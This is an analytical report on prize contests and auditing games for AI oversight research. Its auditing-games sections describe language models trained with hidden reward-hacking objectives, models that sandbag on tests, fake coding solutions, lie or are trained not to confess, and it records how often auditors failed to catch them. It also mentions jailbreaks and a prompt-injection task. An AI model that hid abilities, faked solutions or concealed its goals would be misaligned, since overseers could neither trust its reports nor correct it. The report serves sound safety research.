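ARC first replies that trained networks contain all the messiness of random ones, plus more structure. Interpretability researchers can often explain part of a network's behaviour but not the complicated remainder. ARC thinks that being able to account for this remainder would make it easier to study what training adds. If the random case proves impossible, ARC wants to learn this early and drop the project.

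The reply gives a good reason to study random networks first but doesn't show that the methods will carry over. ARC says its confidence rests mainly on examples, philosophical argument and the lack of a convincing counterexample, and it describes the choice of project as a judgement call.

Its second reply is that if the organisers described how they trained their networks, entrants could train thousands of similar ones, sample the answers and fit a program that predicts the output from the weights. Such a program might win without revealing anything about how the networks work. TrojAI's weight analysis did something similar, and it often failed on models from other rounds.

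ARC's contest already allowed offline fitting, which AIcrowd admitted it could not track, but the method did not come to dominate. A Phase 1 team that trained a predictor on half a million random networks estimated that all further work on the formulas could improve the score only about twofold. Trained networks probably have more regularities for such a predictor to learn, so ARC's concern is reasonable.

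A predictor fitted this way also needs many correct answers to learn from. These are available for the average output of a small network, but they would not be for the question ARC eventually wants to answer, which is whether a system would do something terrible in a situation nobody has tried.

The contest's focus on averages also limits what its results show. Sampling estimates averages well but is bad at finding rare events. With 65,000 random runs, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event is about 1 in 15,000. Phase 1 therefore tested white-box methods where sampling is strongest, and losing there does not mean they would lose at finding rare failures. But even the 200-fold lead in Phase 2 is only indirect evidence that white-box methods could find a rare failure, because a formula can estimate an average very accurately and still miss the rare case completely.

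## Research prizes decided by expert judges

In 2022, ARC ran a contest in which its own researchers picked every winner. In 2026, it set aside a fifth of its main prize money for the best idea, again with its researchers as judges. Judges can reward ideas that nobody yet knows how to score, and much oversight research consists of such ideas. But reading entries takes time, and experts often disagree about what counts as progress.

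### Proposals for making a model report what it knows

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond, so the video looks normal, but the predictor's internal activity may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. Extracting such information from a model is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions about the vault, using cases where people know the right answer. But a reporter could do equally well on those cases by translating the information in the predictor or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the video has fooled people,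 and then nobody can supply the correct answer for training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods that would produce an honest reporter. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known situations in which earlier ideas would fail. A proposal won at least $5,000 if ARC had to invent a new situation to defeat it. To win $50,000, a proposal had to be new to ARC and either look promising enough or require a new idea to defeat it.

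Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, since true answers ought to be useful. ARC objected that a reporter could pass hidden information through its choice of words. Entrants could prevent this by allowing only short, fixed answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC then objected that a reporter could hide the information in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Proposals that failed at the first objection got an honourable mention and $1,000, while those that failed only at the second won a prize.

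ARC's judges tested each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which it would fail, which was a clearer test than asking which proposal they liked best. The test resembles the public attacks in NIST's encryption contests, except that an attacker there can often run code that breaks the method. ARC's judges could only describe a failure, and they were not always sure it was possible. They admitted this doubt about their objection to one family of proposals, which would have compressed the predictor's internal state before the reporter saw it.

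The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. The judges acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said they had no time to correct mistakes. When one entrant argued that none of the published objections defeated their proposal, an ARC researcher admitted to having misremembered the proposal and possibly misunderstood it, and the two then had to work out in public what it said.

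Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had said at the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem, so the contest could be useful even without many new ideas. One participant, who was not eligible for a prize, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000. The proposals did not seem like substantive progress to the participant, but working on them taught the participant about the problem. In 2026 ARC described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". For the ELK prize, "pedagogical" is probably the relevant description, because ELK was the focus of ARC's research in 2022.

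The contest may also have helped the Alignment Research Center (ARC) find people. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first $70,000 went to eight of 25 entrants. One of them, Jacob Hilton, was publishing research for ARC by 2026, though Hilton might have ended up there anyway.

### Tasks that larger models did worse

From June to October 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to submit tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so a score that fell as models grew might reveal that training was teaching them something undesirable. The organisers could measure the fall, but reviewers had to judge whether the task was important and whether the effect was strong and general enough to deserve a prize.

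*Inverse Scaling Prize* reports 43 submissions and four winners in the first round. By the end of the second, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, there had been more than 80 submissions, and the organisers had left most of the money unspent:

| Tier | Prize | Number available | Number awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | $5,000 | 10 | 11 |

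The judges withheld the grand prize because they found no major problem that was robust enough and would matter in the long term. The winning tasks were mostly simple. One told a model to redefine π as 462 and asked for the first digit of π, and larger models more often answered 3. Another told the model to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", and larger models tended to give the familiar ending instead.

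Readers soon noticed weaknesses in two of the winning tasks. One tested a simple form of logical argument, but the correct answer always seemed to be "yes", so a model's score could fall just because it answered "no" more often. The other tested prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it is supposed to process. In the published example, the line with the planted instruction began with a capital letter, while all the earlier lines began with lowercase letters. A commenter found that a newer OpenAI model got the example right once that capital was made lowercase. The judges could have caught both problems with quick checks, such as scoring a program that always gives the same answer.

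Larger models later reversed some of the trends. Google researchers tried the four first-round tasks on a bigger model, PaLM, and performance began to improve again on all but one. One of the prize's organisers objected that they had changed some of the tasks, for instance by adding a worked example, and the researchers revised their paper. But in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on a task called hindsight neglect. In that task, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing a series of examples in which the good bets all happened to win.

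The judges were therefore right not to treat these trends as lasting problems. They may have undervalued the prompt-injection task, though, since such attacks have become a leading security concern for AI agents. The contest also gave researchers useful material. The resulting paper, *Inverse Scaling*, analyses 11 datasets and proposes four causes of inverse scaling, including a tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions.

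### Martian's $1 million programme

Martian announced its $1 million interpretability programme in late 2025. Martian builds interpretability tools itself, but its account of the field is harsh. It argues that current methods have four failings:

- They do not generalise. An explanation may fit the examples a researcher studied without describing how the model works.
- They are not useful. Engineers rely on few of them to build or secure real systems.
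- They are incomplete. In a well-known case, researchers explained how the small language model GPT-2 completes one kind of template sentence, but not how it works out who a pronoun refers to in ordinary text.
- They do not scale. Detailed explanations take enormous effort even for small models, and most methods examine a single pass through the model, whereas newer systems reason over many steps and use outside tools.

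The second and third complaints are well supported. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, of ARC's small test models, the largest its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

Martian wants entrants to compare their methods with simple alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. It objects to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another, because the best of several weak methods may still be useless. It also asks entrants to test whether a fix damages behaviour that was fine before, since no company would deploy a fix that did.

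These are good standards, but the programme covers so much that judges will find them hard to apply. Martian invites mathematical definitions, benchmarks, methods for transferring findings between models, and tools for regulators. A definition has no baseline to beat, so judges would have to weigh its possible future value against the measured success of a working tool. Experts also disagree about the goal of interpretability research. Particle News' *NeurIPS 2025 Ends With Record Attendance, Deep Split on Interpretability* reports that Google's team is turning towards practical methods, while OpenAI's lead wants to reverse-engineer models more deeply. Judges from the two groups could easily choose different winners.

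Martian offers grants for promising research and awards for finished work, and says it will base both on how much progress a paper "could make" on the four problems. Judging finished work by its potential involves some of the guesswork that a prize is supposed to avoid.

The focus on code generation should help because code is testable, but testing a program does not show whether an explanation of how the model wrote it is correct. A researcher could test the explanation by using it to predict which programs the model will get wrong, or to change one of the model's behaviors without affecting the others. Applications closed in February 2026, and by early December Martian did not appear to have announced any awards.

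### A popular method against a simple baseline

As evidence that interpretability is not yet useful, Martian cites a 2025 result from Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity at each word is a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates that list as a sum of patterns it has learned:

activity ≈ constant + f₁ × pattern₁ + f₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training pushes the autoencoder to use only a few patterns at a time, so most of the weights (f₁, f₂ and so on) are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as violence. Because the autoencoder finds the patterns without labelled examples, it might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had called sparse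 autoencoders "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the method helped with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained them on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying). The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a fitted weight and adds up the results. The researchers expected that a classifier limited to a few of the autoencoder's patterns would ignore accidental features of the training prompts and so do better on the unfamiliar ones.

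The linear probe did better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single pattern scored lower, even after the researchers trained the autoencoder further on chat conversations. Classifiers with five or more patterns almost matched the probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind it on unfamiliar ones. The probe's score was so close to perfect that the autoencoder could hardly have beaten it. But Smith and colleagues had hoped the autoencoder would at least come close, and they took the gap as a sign that it had not found the right concepts.

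The autoencoder did help them clean their data. One of its patterns showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this for both methods, which probably helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler techniques could also spot such problems.

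After this and several other disappointing results, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still thought the autoencoders could help people explore puzzling behaviour in a model.

The researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task. He thought the result was more informative about where interpretability in general is useful than about sparse autoencoders. A better test would be a problem for which nobody has the labelled data that a probe needs. For example, a program that guesses people's jobs from their biographies may rely on gender, and its developers may have no examples that separate gender from occupation. They can still look through the patterns an autoencoder finds and remove those related to gender.

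Another researcher later got good results on that task just by deleting gendered words. Marks accepted that this made the success less impressive, but said harder versions would need interpretability. A commenter doubted that such cases would come up much, because anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect data instead. Marks's argument is sound in principle, but it needs an example that a simple baseline cannot solve.

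*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later avoided the dispute over tasks by testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. It reports that they recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real models may be organised differently, but the result makes it harder to blame the earlier failures entirely on a poor choice of task.

A panel of experts would probably have given a prize to work on sparse autoencoders before researchers compared them with strong baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that easily misled the researchers and repeatedly disappeared once they built a strong baseline. Judges who only read the papers would have been even less likely to notice the problem. They could have asked for a baseline, but somebody would still have had to build a good one.

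### More papers than judges can read

Judging was slow even before AI could write the entries. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received only 99 entries over four rounds, but the time it required from its organisers was one of its main limitations.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shows how much reviewers' workload has grown. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but its public list has 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members is responsible for about 50, up from 24, although they can pass some to outside reviewers.

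The committee adopted several rules as experiments. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly, which also lets reviewers use AI on a paper without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. At least one author of each paper must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

The videos would take about 700 hours to watch, or seven hours for each committee member. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the videos, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. This saves time but risks rejecting a good result from a bad speaker. A fluent speaker could also read out an AI-written explanation. A short live interview would test understanding better, but would be practical only for a shortlist.

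Good writing has also become a weaker sign of good work because AI can now produce it. STOC gives substantial weight to clear exposition, which helps its overworked reviewers. In mathematics, reviewers can also check the proof, sometimes by computer. A judge reading an ELK proposal has only the argument, so a persuasive account of a bad idea could do more damage there.

Limits on entries could also keep out capable outsiders. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. It allows each author up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. In a prize contest, a rule like that would favour established researchers over outsiders such as the insurance-company team that came fourth in DARPA's desert race.

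Under ARC's ELK rules, when several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish an objection that every later entry had to answer, which was a fairer way to save the judges' time. Entrants can now have an AI model check a draft against all the published objections before they submit it, so the judges should see fewer proposals that fail for a known reason.

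## Blind audits of models with hidden flaws

In a blind audit, the organisers already know what is wrong with the model and check the auditors' answer against what they know. The judges of a research prize usually have no known answer to check against. The auditors may know only that something could be wrong, much like an engineer checking a new model, whereas entrants to a backdoor contest know what kind of fault to look for.

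### Casper's two puzzles

In February 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper published two small neural networks and challenged people to work out the rule behind each one's training labels. Interpretability researchers usually picked their own models and tasks, and Casper suspected they picked ones that suited their methods.

The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the labeling rule compared each picture with one particular image. Pictures very similar to it or very different from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that some units near the end of the network responded to pictures like the image and others to pictures unlike it. The network gave the label 1 if either kind responded. They tested this explanation by altering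 the network's internal activity and checking that its labels matched their predictions.

Someone else found the rule just by playing with the model, because Casper had published the image as a hint, which he later regretted.

The second network was trained to label pairs of numbers according to a complicated formula with square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network produced its labels but did not recover the formula. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they argue that nobody could recover it from the network, because the network had never learned it. The network seemed to label each pair by comparing it with nearby examples from its training. Casper had asked for the formula but accepted this answer "with an asterisk".

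That was a fair decision, and it exposed a weakness in Casper's answer key, which described how the training data had been labelled rather than what the network had learned. Organisers who plant a flaw need to check that the model has it.

The puzzles were tiny, and the prize money was $1,500, which went to charity at the winners' request. But several other people got stuck on the puzzles, which Casper had expected to take longer to solve.

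### Auditing games

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in March 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training by exploiting faults in the grading. They did this partly by training it on documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the objective. Three of four auditing teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

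This result shows that people can find a planted objective without being told what it is. It does not show how much interpretability helped, because auditors with several tools may find the answer using any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues later borrowed two black-box auditing techniques from the game: letting the model write the user's next message, and letting it continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

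Anthropic's game included no innocent models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that did. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, and three were innocent. Some of the innocent models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

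A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to each sandbagging model and no more than 50 percent to each innocent one, and present evidence that the referee found clear. The team could not compare the suspect models with each other, because an evaluator would normally have only one new model to examine.

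The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but also all three models that weren't sandbagging, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full ability, which let the team identify Cedar as sandbagging. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team ran out of time to try it on every model and task. It finished with two right out of five.

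A team that accused all five models would also have got two right, and in a game without innocent models it would have scored perfectly. False alarms were also a problem for TrojAI's detectors, so an audit contest needs some innocent models. But one blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

The blue team also had linear probes for deception, which would have led to somewhat better predictions than reading transcripts did. But the probes gave some false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

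### How much a tool helps an investigator

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. This let them run the same audit many times with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original did.

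The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three simple black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
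| The same tools, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing the model's internal activity to make it more candid) | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools helped with only some of the models. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

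Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, for example by showing a tool's output to an AI model and asking it to name the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use them. For example, in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. With honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

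The agent could also miss the meaning of a useful clue. In a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for fake solutions. The autoencoder did help with another model, which opposed AI regulation. The agent found this opposition in eight of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in only one run without it, but it found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

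A contest that scores only a tool's output could therefore reward something that does not help an auditor. AuditBench is a lenient test because the agent gets ten guesses and, since all 56 models have a hidden flaw, faces no penalty for false accusations. Its agent is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of the same tools.

### Schmidt Sciences' lie-detection contest

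*Did You Lie?* points out that researchers have no highly capable models that are known to deceive people strategically, and suggests games between red and blue teams instead. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 contest was such a game, in which red teams supplied lies for blue teams to detect.

Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each red team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 of computing, on top of the $15,000 for delivering an agreed dataset. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) says that nine teams made datasets. If all nine received the maximum of $27,000, the test data cost $243,000, almost five times the $50,000 prize pool for detectors.

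The blue teams competed in July. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The organisers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when not under pressure to lie. Detectors ran without internet access and had 30 minutes for each set of 400 conversations.

Cadenza Labs wanted to know how much white-box access adds to black-box tools. The clearest evidence so far comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led both leaderboards for most of the contest. These are average ROC-AUCs on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus:

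| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' black-box baseline | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best white-box baseline | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI's black-box detector used a small trusted model as a judge. The judge answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, listed the factual claims in that reply, and then decided whether the reply was honest. The white-box version also measured how the suspect model rated its own honesty and, in some cases, used a linear probe. These additions raised the average score by only about 0.02. The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.97 with its white-box entry and 0.95 with its black-box one.

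The strong black-box results may depend on the kind of lie. Many of the practice examples were false statements about well-known facts, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta, and a judge can recognise these from its own knowledge. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. The suspect model could reliably answer half of them and always got the rest wrong. Every question was paired with the same reply, "I don't know", so the reply contained no clue. Three judges still had ROC-AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because the judge and the suspect can usually answer the same questions. This overlap in knowledge would help much less if the suspect knew far more than the judge, or if it lied about its own actions.

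White-box methods also had problems. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of other datasets, and each probe rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a better probe, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.94 on models with hidden goals, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe. The new probe was trained on 163,016 conversations and used activity from six layers of the model instead of one. The comparison is rough because the earlier result was averaged over two base models and the new one used only one of them. Both probes were also trained separately for each model they examined.

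White-box access may be more useful than the contest results suggest. The organisers made some ordinary models lie by adding small sets of extra weights. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that, because of a fix to the starter software on 22 July, nobody knows whether the official white-box tests of one model family included those weights. If they did not, the detectors were examining the internal activity of the original model, which had not been trained to lie.

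Other problems were easier to avoid. The organisers' baseline almost solved Iris, which left entrants little to improve there. The organisers changed the ranking measure to ROC-AUC after the third week. In the first week, one black-box entry did far better than all the others, which led EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods. The organisers later disqualified that entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

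Teams barely spoke to each other during the contest. EleutherAI says it learned more from a short exchange with SAIN afterwards than from its last two weeks of working alone. It suggests two-week rounds in which winners publish their methods before the next round begins.

The prizes were to depend on hidden test data instead of the leaderboards, and Cadenza Labs planned to present them in Boston on 25 August. It does not appear to have published a final ranking.

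Schmidt Sciences' separate research grants have a stricter condition. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* calls for tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights, and says good results could lead to a much larger programme. Applications closed on 26 May and applicants were due to hear in the summer, but no list of recipients seems to be public.

### Flaws that nobody planted

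Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that interpretability tools can often detect, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than natural ones, because a model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

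*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked through ordinary models' responses for anything unexpected, such as a strange coding error. It then edited the prompt, ran the model again and measured whether the behaviour changed. If misleading variable names caused the error, for example, renaming the variables should prevent it.

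Karvonen and colleagues then showed other AI models the original conversation and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games with planted flaws. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

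This is a good reason to doubt that success on planted flaws will transfer, but the task was also different. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while these predictors already knew the behaviour and had to identify its cause. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple. A fairer comparison would use the same tools for the same task on both planted and natural flaws.

Natural flaws also make it harder to write an answer key. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from models that had no special training in lying. They used a neutral question to record what a model believed, then applied pressure, such as a role that gave it a reason to lie. When another AI model reviewed the labels, about a quarter changed. Hopkins and colleagues still find the corrected labels hard to trust, partly because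 a model playing a role may not be lying in the ordinary sense.

Detectors trained on half of the types of lie had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Bad labels may explain part of the drop, since a detector can learn to recognise role-play prompts if every role-play answer is labelled a lie.

### A natural flaw that organisers can measure

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* avoids the labelling problem by choosing a weakness that is easy to test. A model may solve a mathematics problem by reasoning that would work with any numbers, or by relying on something specific to that version of the problem. Entrants have to say which approach a model used. The models all did well in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026.

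For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer for different inputs. In a geometry problem, for instance, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and still know the correct answer. They call a model's solution spurious if the model gets the original problem right but most of the altered versions wrong, and they leave out unclear cases. Nobody planted these weaknesses, and the key depends only on whether the model's answers are correct.

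The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives entrants 150 problems to practise on, and the organisers keep another 30 hidden. With at least eight models, that makes about 240 hidden cases. Entries run offline on the organisers' computers, with up to an hour per problem on eight processors. Researchers can also apply with a one-page proposal to use up to 128 H200s, which are powerful AI processors. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

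The organisers tested two baselines before the contest opened. A linear probe was right 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A method based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right 69 percent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The hidden test is small for choosing a winner. Suppose 30 equally good entries would each be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. On 240 independent cases, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 240), or about 3 points, and the luckiest entry would typically score about 76 percent. Luck probably has a larger effect than this, because the 240 cases come from only 30 problems. The organisers also planned to show scores on the hidden problems during the contest, so entrants could tune their methods to those problems, although submissions are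 limited.

A high score also wouldn't show that a method works on unfamiliar models, because the practice material covers every type of model in the hidden test.

Entrants can use a model's behaviour as well as its internal activity, so a program could write variations of a problem and test whether the model still solves them. Such a program would be useful to someone choosing a model, but it might win without revealing anything about how the model reasons. None of the three baselines the organisers planned works this way, so they should add one that does before treating a good score as a success for interpretability.

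The challenge is one of the official competitions that NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, announced in July. Entries closed on 25 October, and the workshop is on 11 December. The organisers had not published any results by 5 December.

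## A design for an oversight competition, built from the cases

The AIMO organisers will learn which method best predicts a robust answer, but not whether an engineer can use it. The same is true of nearly every oversight contest in the table below. A dash means "not applicable" or "not reported".

| Case | What was scored | What was hidden | Baseline | Gaming found | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
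| Farm machinery | Performance in field trials | Nothing | Horse ploughing, for steam cultivators | None reported | Winners advertised their awards; sales unknown |
| Driverless races | Time to finish the course | Exact route, until two hours before the 2005 start | The 2004 result | None reported | Contestants helped build the industry |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Software flaws found and fixed | 63 planted flaws | Added afterwards | Wrong patches that passed automated checks | Maintainers accept fixes but rarely run the systems |
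| Netflix Prize | Accuracy of predicted ratings | The ratings that decided the prize | Netflix's own system | None reported | Two component models, not the winning blend |
| Deepfake detection | Probabilities given to real and fake videos | Final test, half from the internet | Always answering 50 percent | None shown; two teams disqualified over data | Little sign of any |
| Encryption standards | Resistance to attack, and speed | Nothing | – | None reported | Winners become federal standards |
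| Efficient refrigerator | Electricity use, then units sold | Nothing | Similar models on sale | None reported | Under 100,000 sold by April 1997 |
| Laboratory inspections | Not yet announced | – | – | – | No laboratory named |
| TrojAI | Telling backdoored models from clean ones | Test models on a sealed computer | Random guessing | Detectors tuned to one round's models | No named user |
| ARC estimation contest | Error multiplied by computing used | Newly generated networks | Random sampling | Computing that the meter missed | Too early |
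| ELK prize | Whether judges could describe a failure | Nothing | – | None reported | Perhaps recruitment |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Falling scores in larger models, plus judgement | – | – | None shown | Research datasets |
| Casper's puzzles | Explanation of a network's labels | The labelling rule | – | One solver used a published hint | – |
| Lie-detection contest | Telling lies from honest answers | Final test data | A black-box judge | An entry with a stronger judge than allowed | Too early |
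| AIMO contest | Telling robust answers from spurious ones | 30 problems | 69 percent, from signs of confidence | None reported | Too early |

NIST could promise that government agencies would use the winner, and the electricity companies paid only for refrigerators that sold. No oversight contest has had a customer like that. A 2024 contest came closest to testing a tool on its users, by having people look at pictures from entrants' tools and pick the hidden trigger from eight options.

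### A proposal for coding models

This section proposes a competition that nobody has run. It would reward tools that help engineers find hidden faults in AI models that write software. The numbers of models, engineers and dollars are illustrative.

Coding models suit a contest because organisers can run the code the models write. Showing that a program cheats on its tests is much easier than showing that a statement is a lie.

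Organisers would plant most of the faults by giving models extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues have already made two suitable models. One writes code that recognises the test cases of an impossible problem and returns the expected answers, then presents the code as a complete solution. The other leaves loopholes when it writes a reward function, the program that scores a second AI system during training.

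Each faulty model would be paired with a sound one that had received the same amount of extra training, but on harmless material, so that false alarms would lower a tool's score. Organisers would also run every faulty model to confirm that the fault appears, because the network in Casper's second puzzle had never learned the official answer.

Some entrants will be right to flag a model with no planted fault, because ordinary models have faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues left their original model's odd habits in place, and acknowledge that this makes it harder to judge who has won an audit. TrojAI counted such discoveries as mistakes. A fairer rule would count a discovery as a success if the entrant supplies an input that makes the model misbehave and the judges can reproduce the result.

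The organisers should also fix the answer key before anyone enters. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test on models that predict patient outcomes. The researchers stored the models and a sealed list of planted flaws in a private repository on 9 November 2026, eight days before they stored the auditor's replies. Organisers could go further and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the key, which would expose any later change without revealing the answers.

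### An open round with strong baselines

Teams would start with 300 labelled models from three model families. Half would be faulty, with five types of fault among them. Organisers would plant each type in several ways, because the method strongly affects how often audits succeed. Averaged across its tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of its attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

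Organisers would publish their baselines on the first day, as the European Space Agency did, so that nobody spends months on a problem that a simple method has already solved. At least one baseline should be an ordinary script. In the clinical test, seven of the models had a flaw that reversed the effect of one piece of information, such as the patient's age. A script found all seven, while a language model that could only query the models found the same six in each of its three attempts and missed the one whose flaw changed predictions the least.

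White-box tools also need a comparison that isolates what they add, which Anthropic's auditing game lacked. *Pando* (2026) offers a good method. It trains a language model to follow a secret yes-or-no rule about ten named fields. Every auditing agent sees the same ten questions with the model's answers, and some agents also see an interpretability tool's output for those questions. The agents then predict the model's answers to new questions. If the agents with the tool do better, the extra information must have come from inside the model.

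### A sealed round on unfamiliar models

The sealed round would have 300 faulty models and 300 sound ones, in three equal parts:

- familiar model families with new types of fault
- new families with familiar types of fault
- new families with new types of fault

TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from another round, and the cause was hard to identify because several things had changed between rounds. In this design, a drop in performance on only one part of the test would point to the cause.

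An oversight contest could choose its hidden model families and fault types at random, as a contest at Stanford University did with its benchmarks. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* explains that entrants write programs to predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system. Before preparing the data, the organisers randomly assigned whole benchmarks to a public or a private pool, so the final questions come from benchmarks outside the training pool. The AIMO contest, by contrast, covers every type of test model in its practice material.

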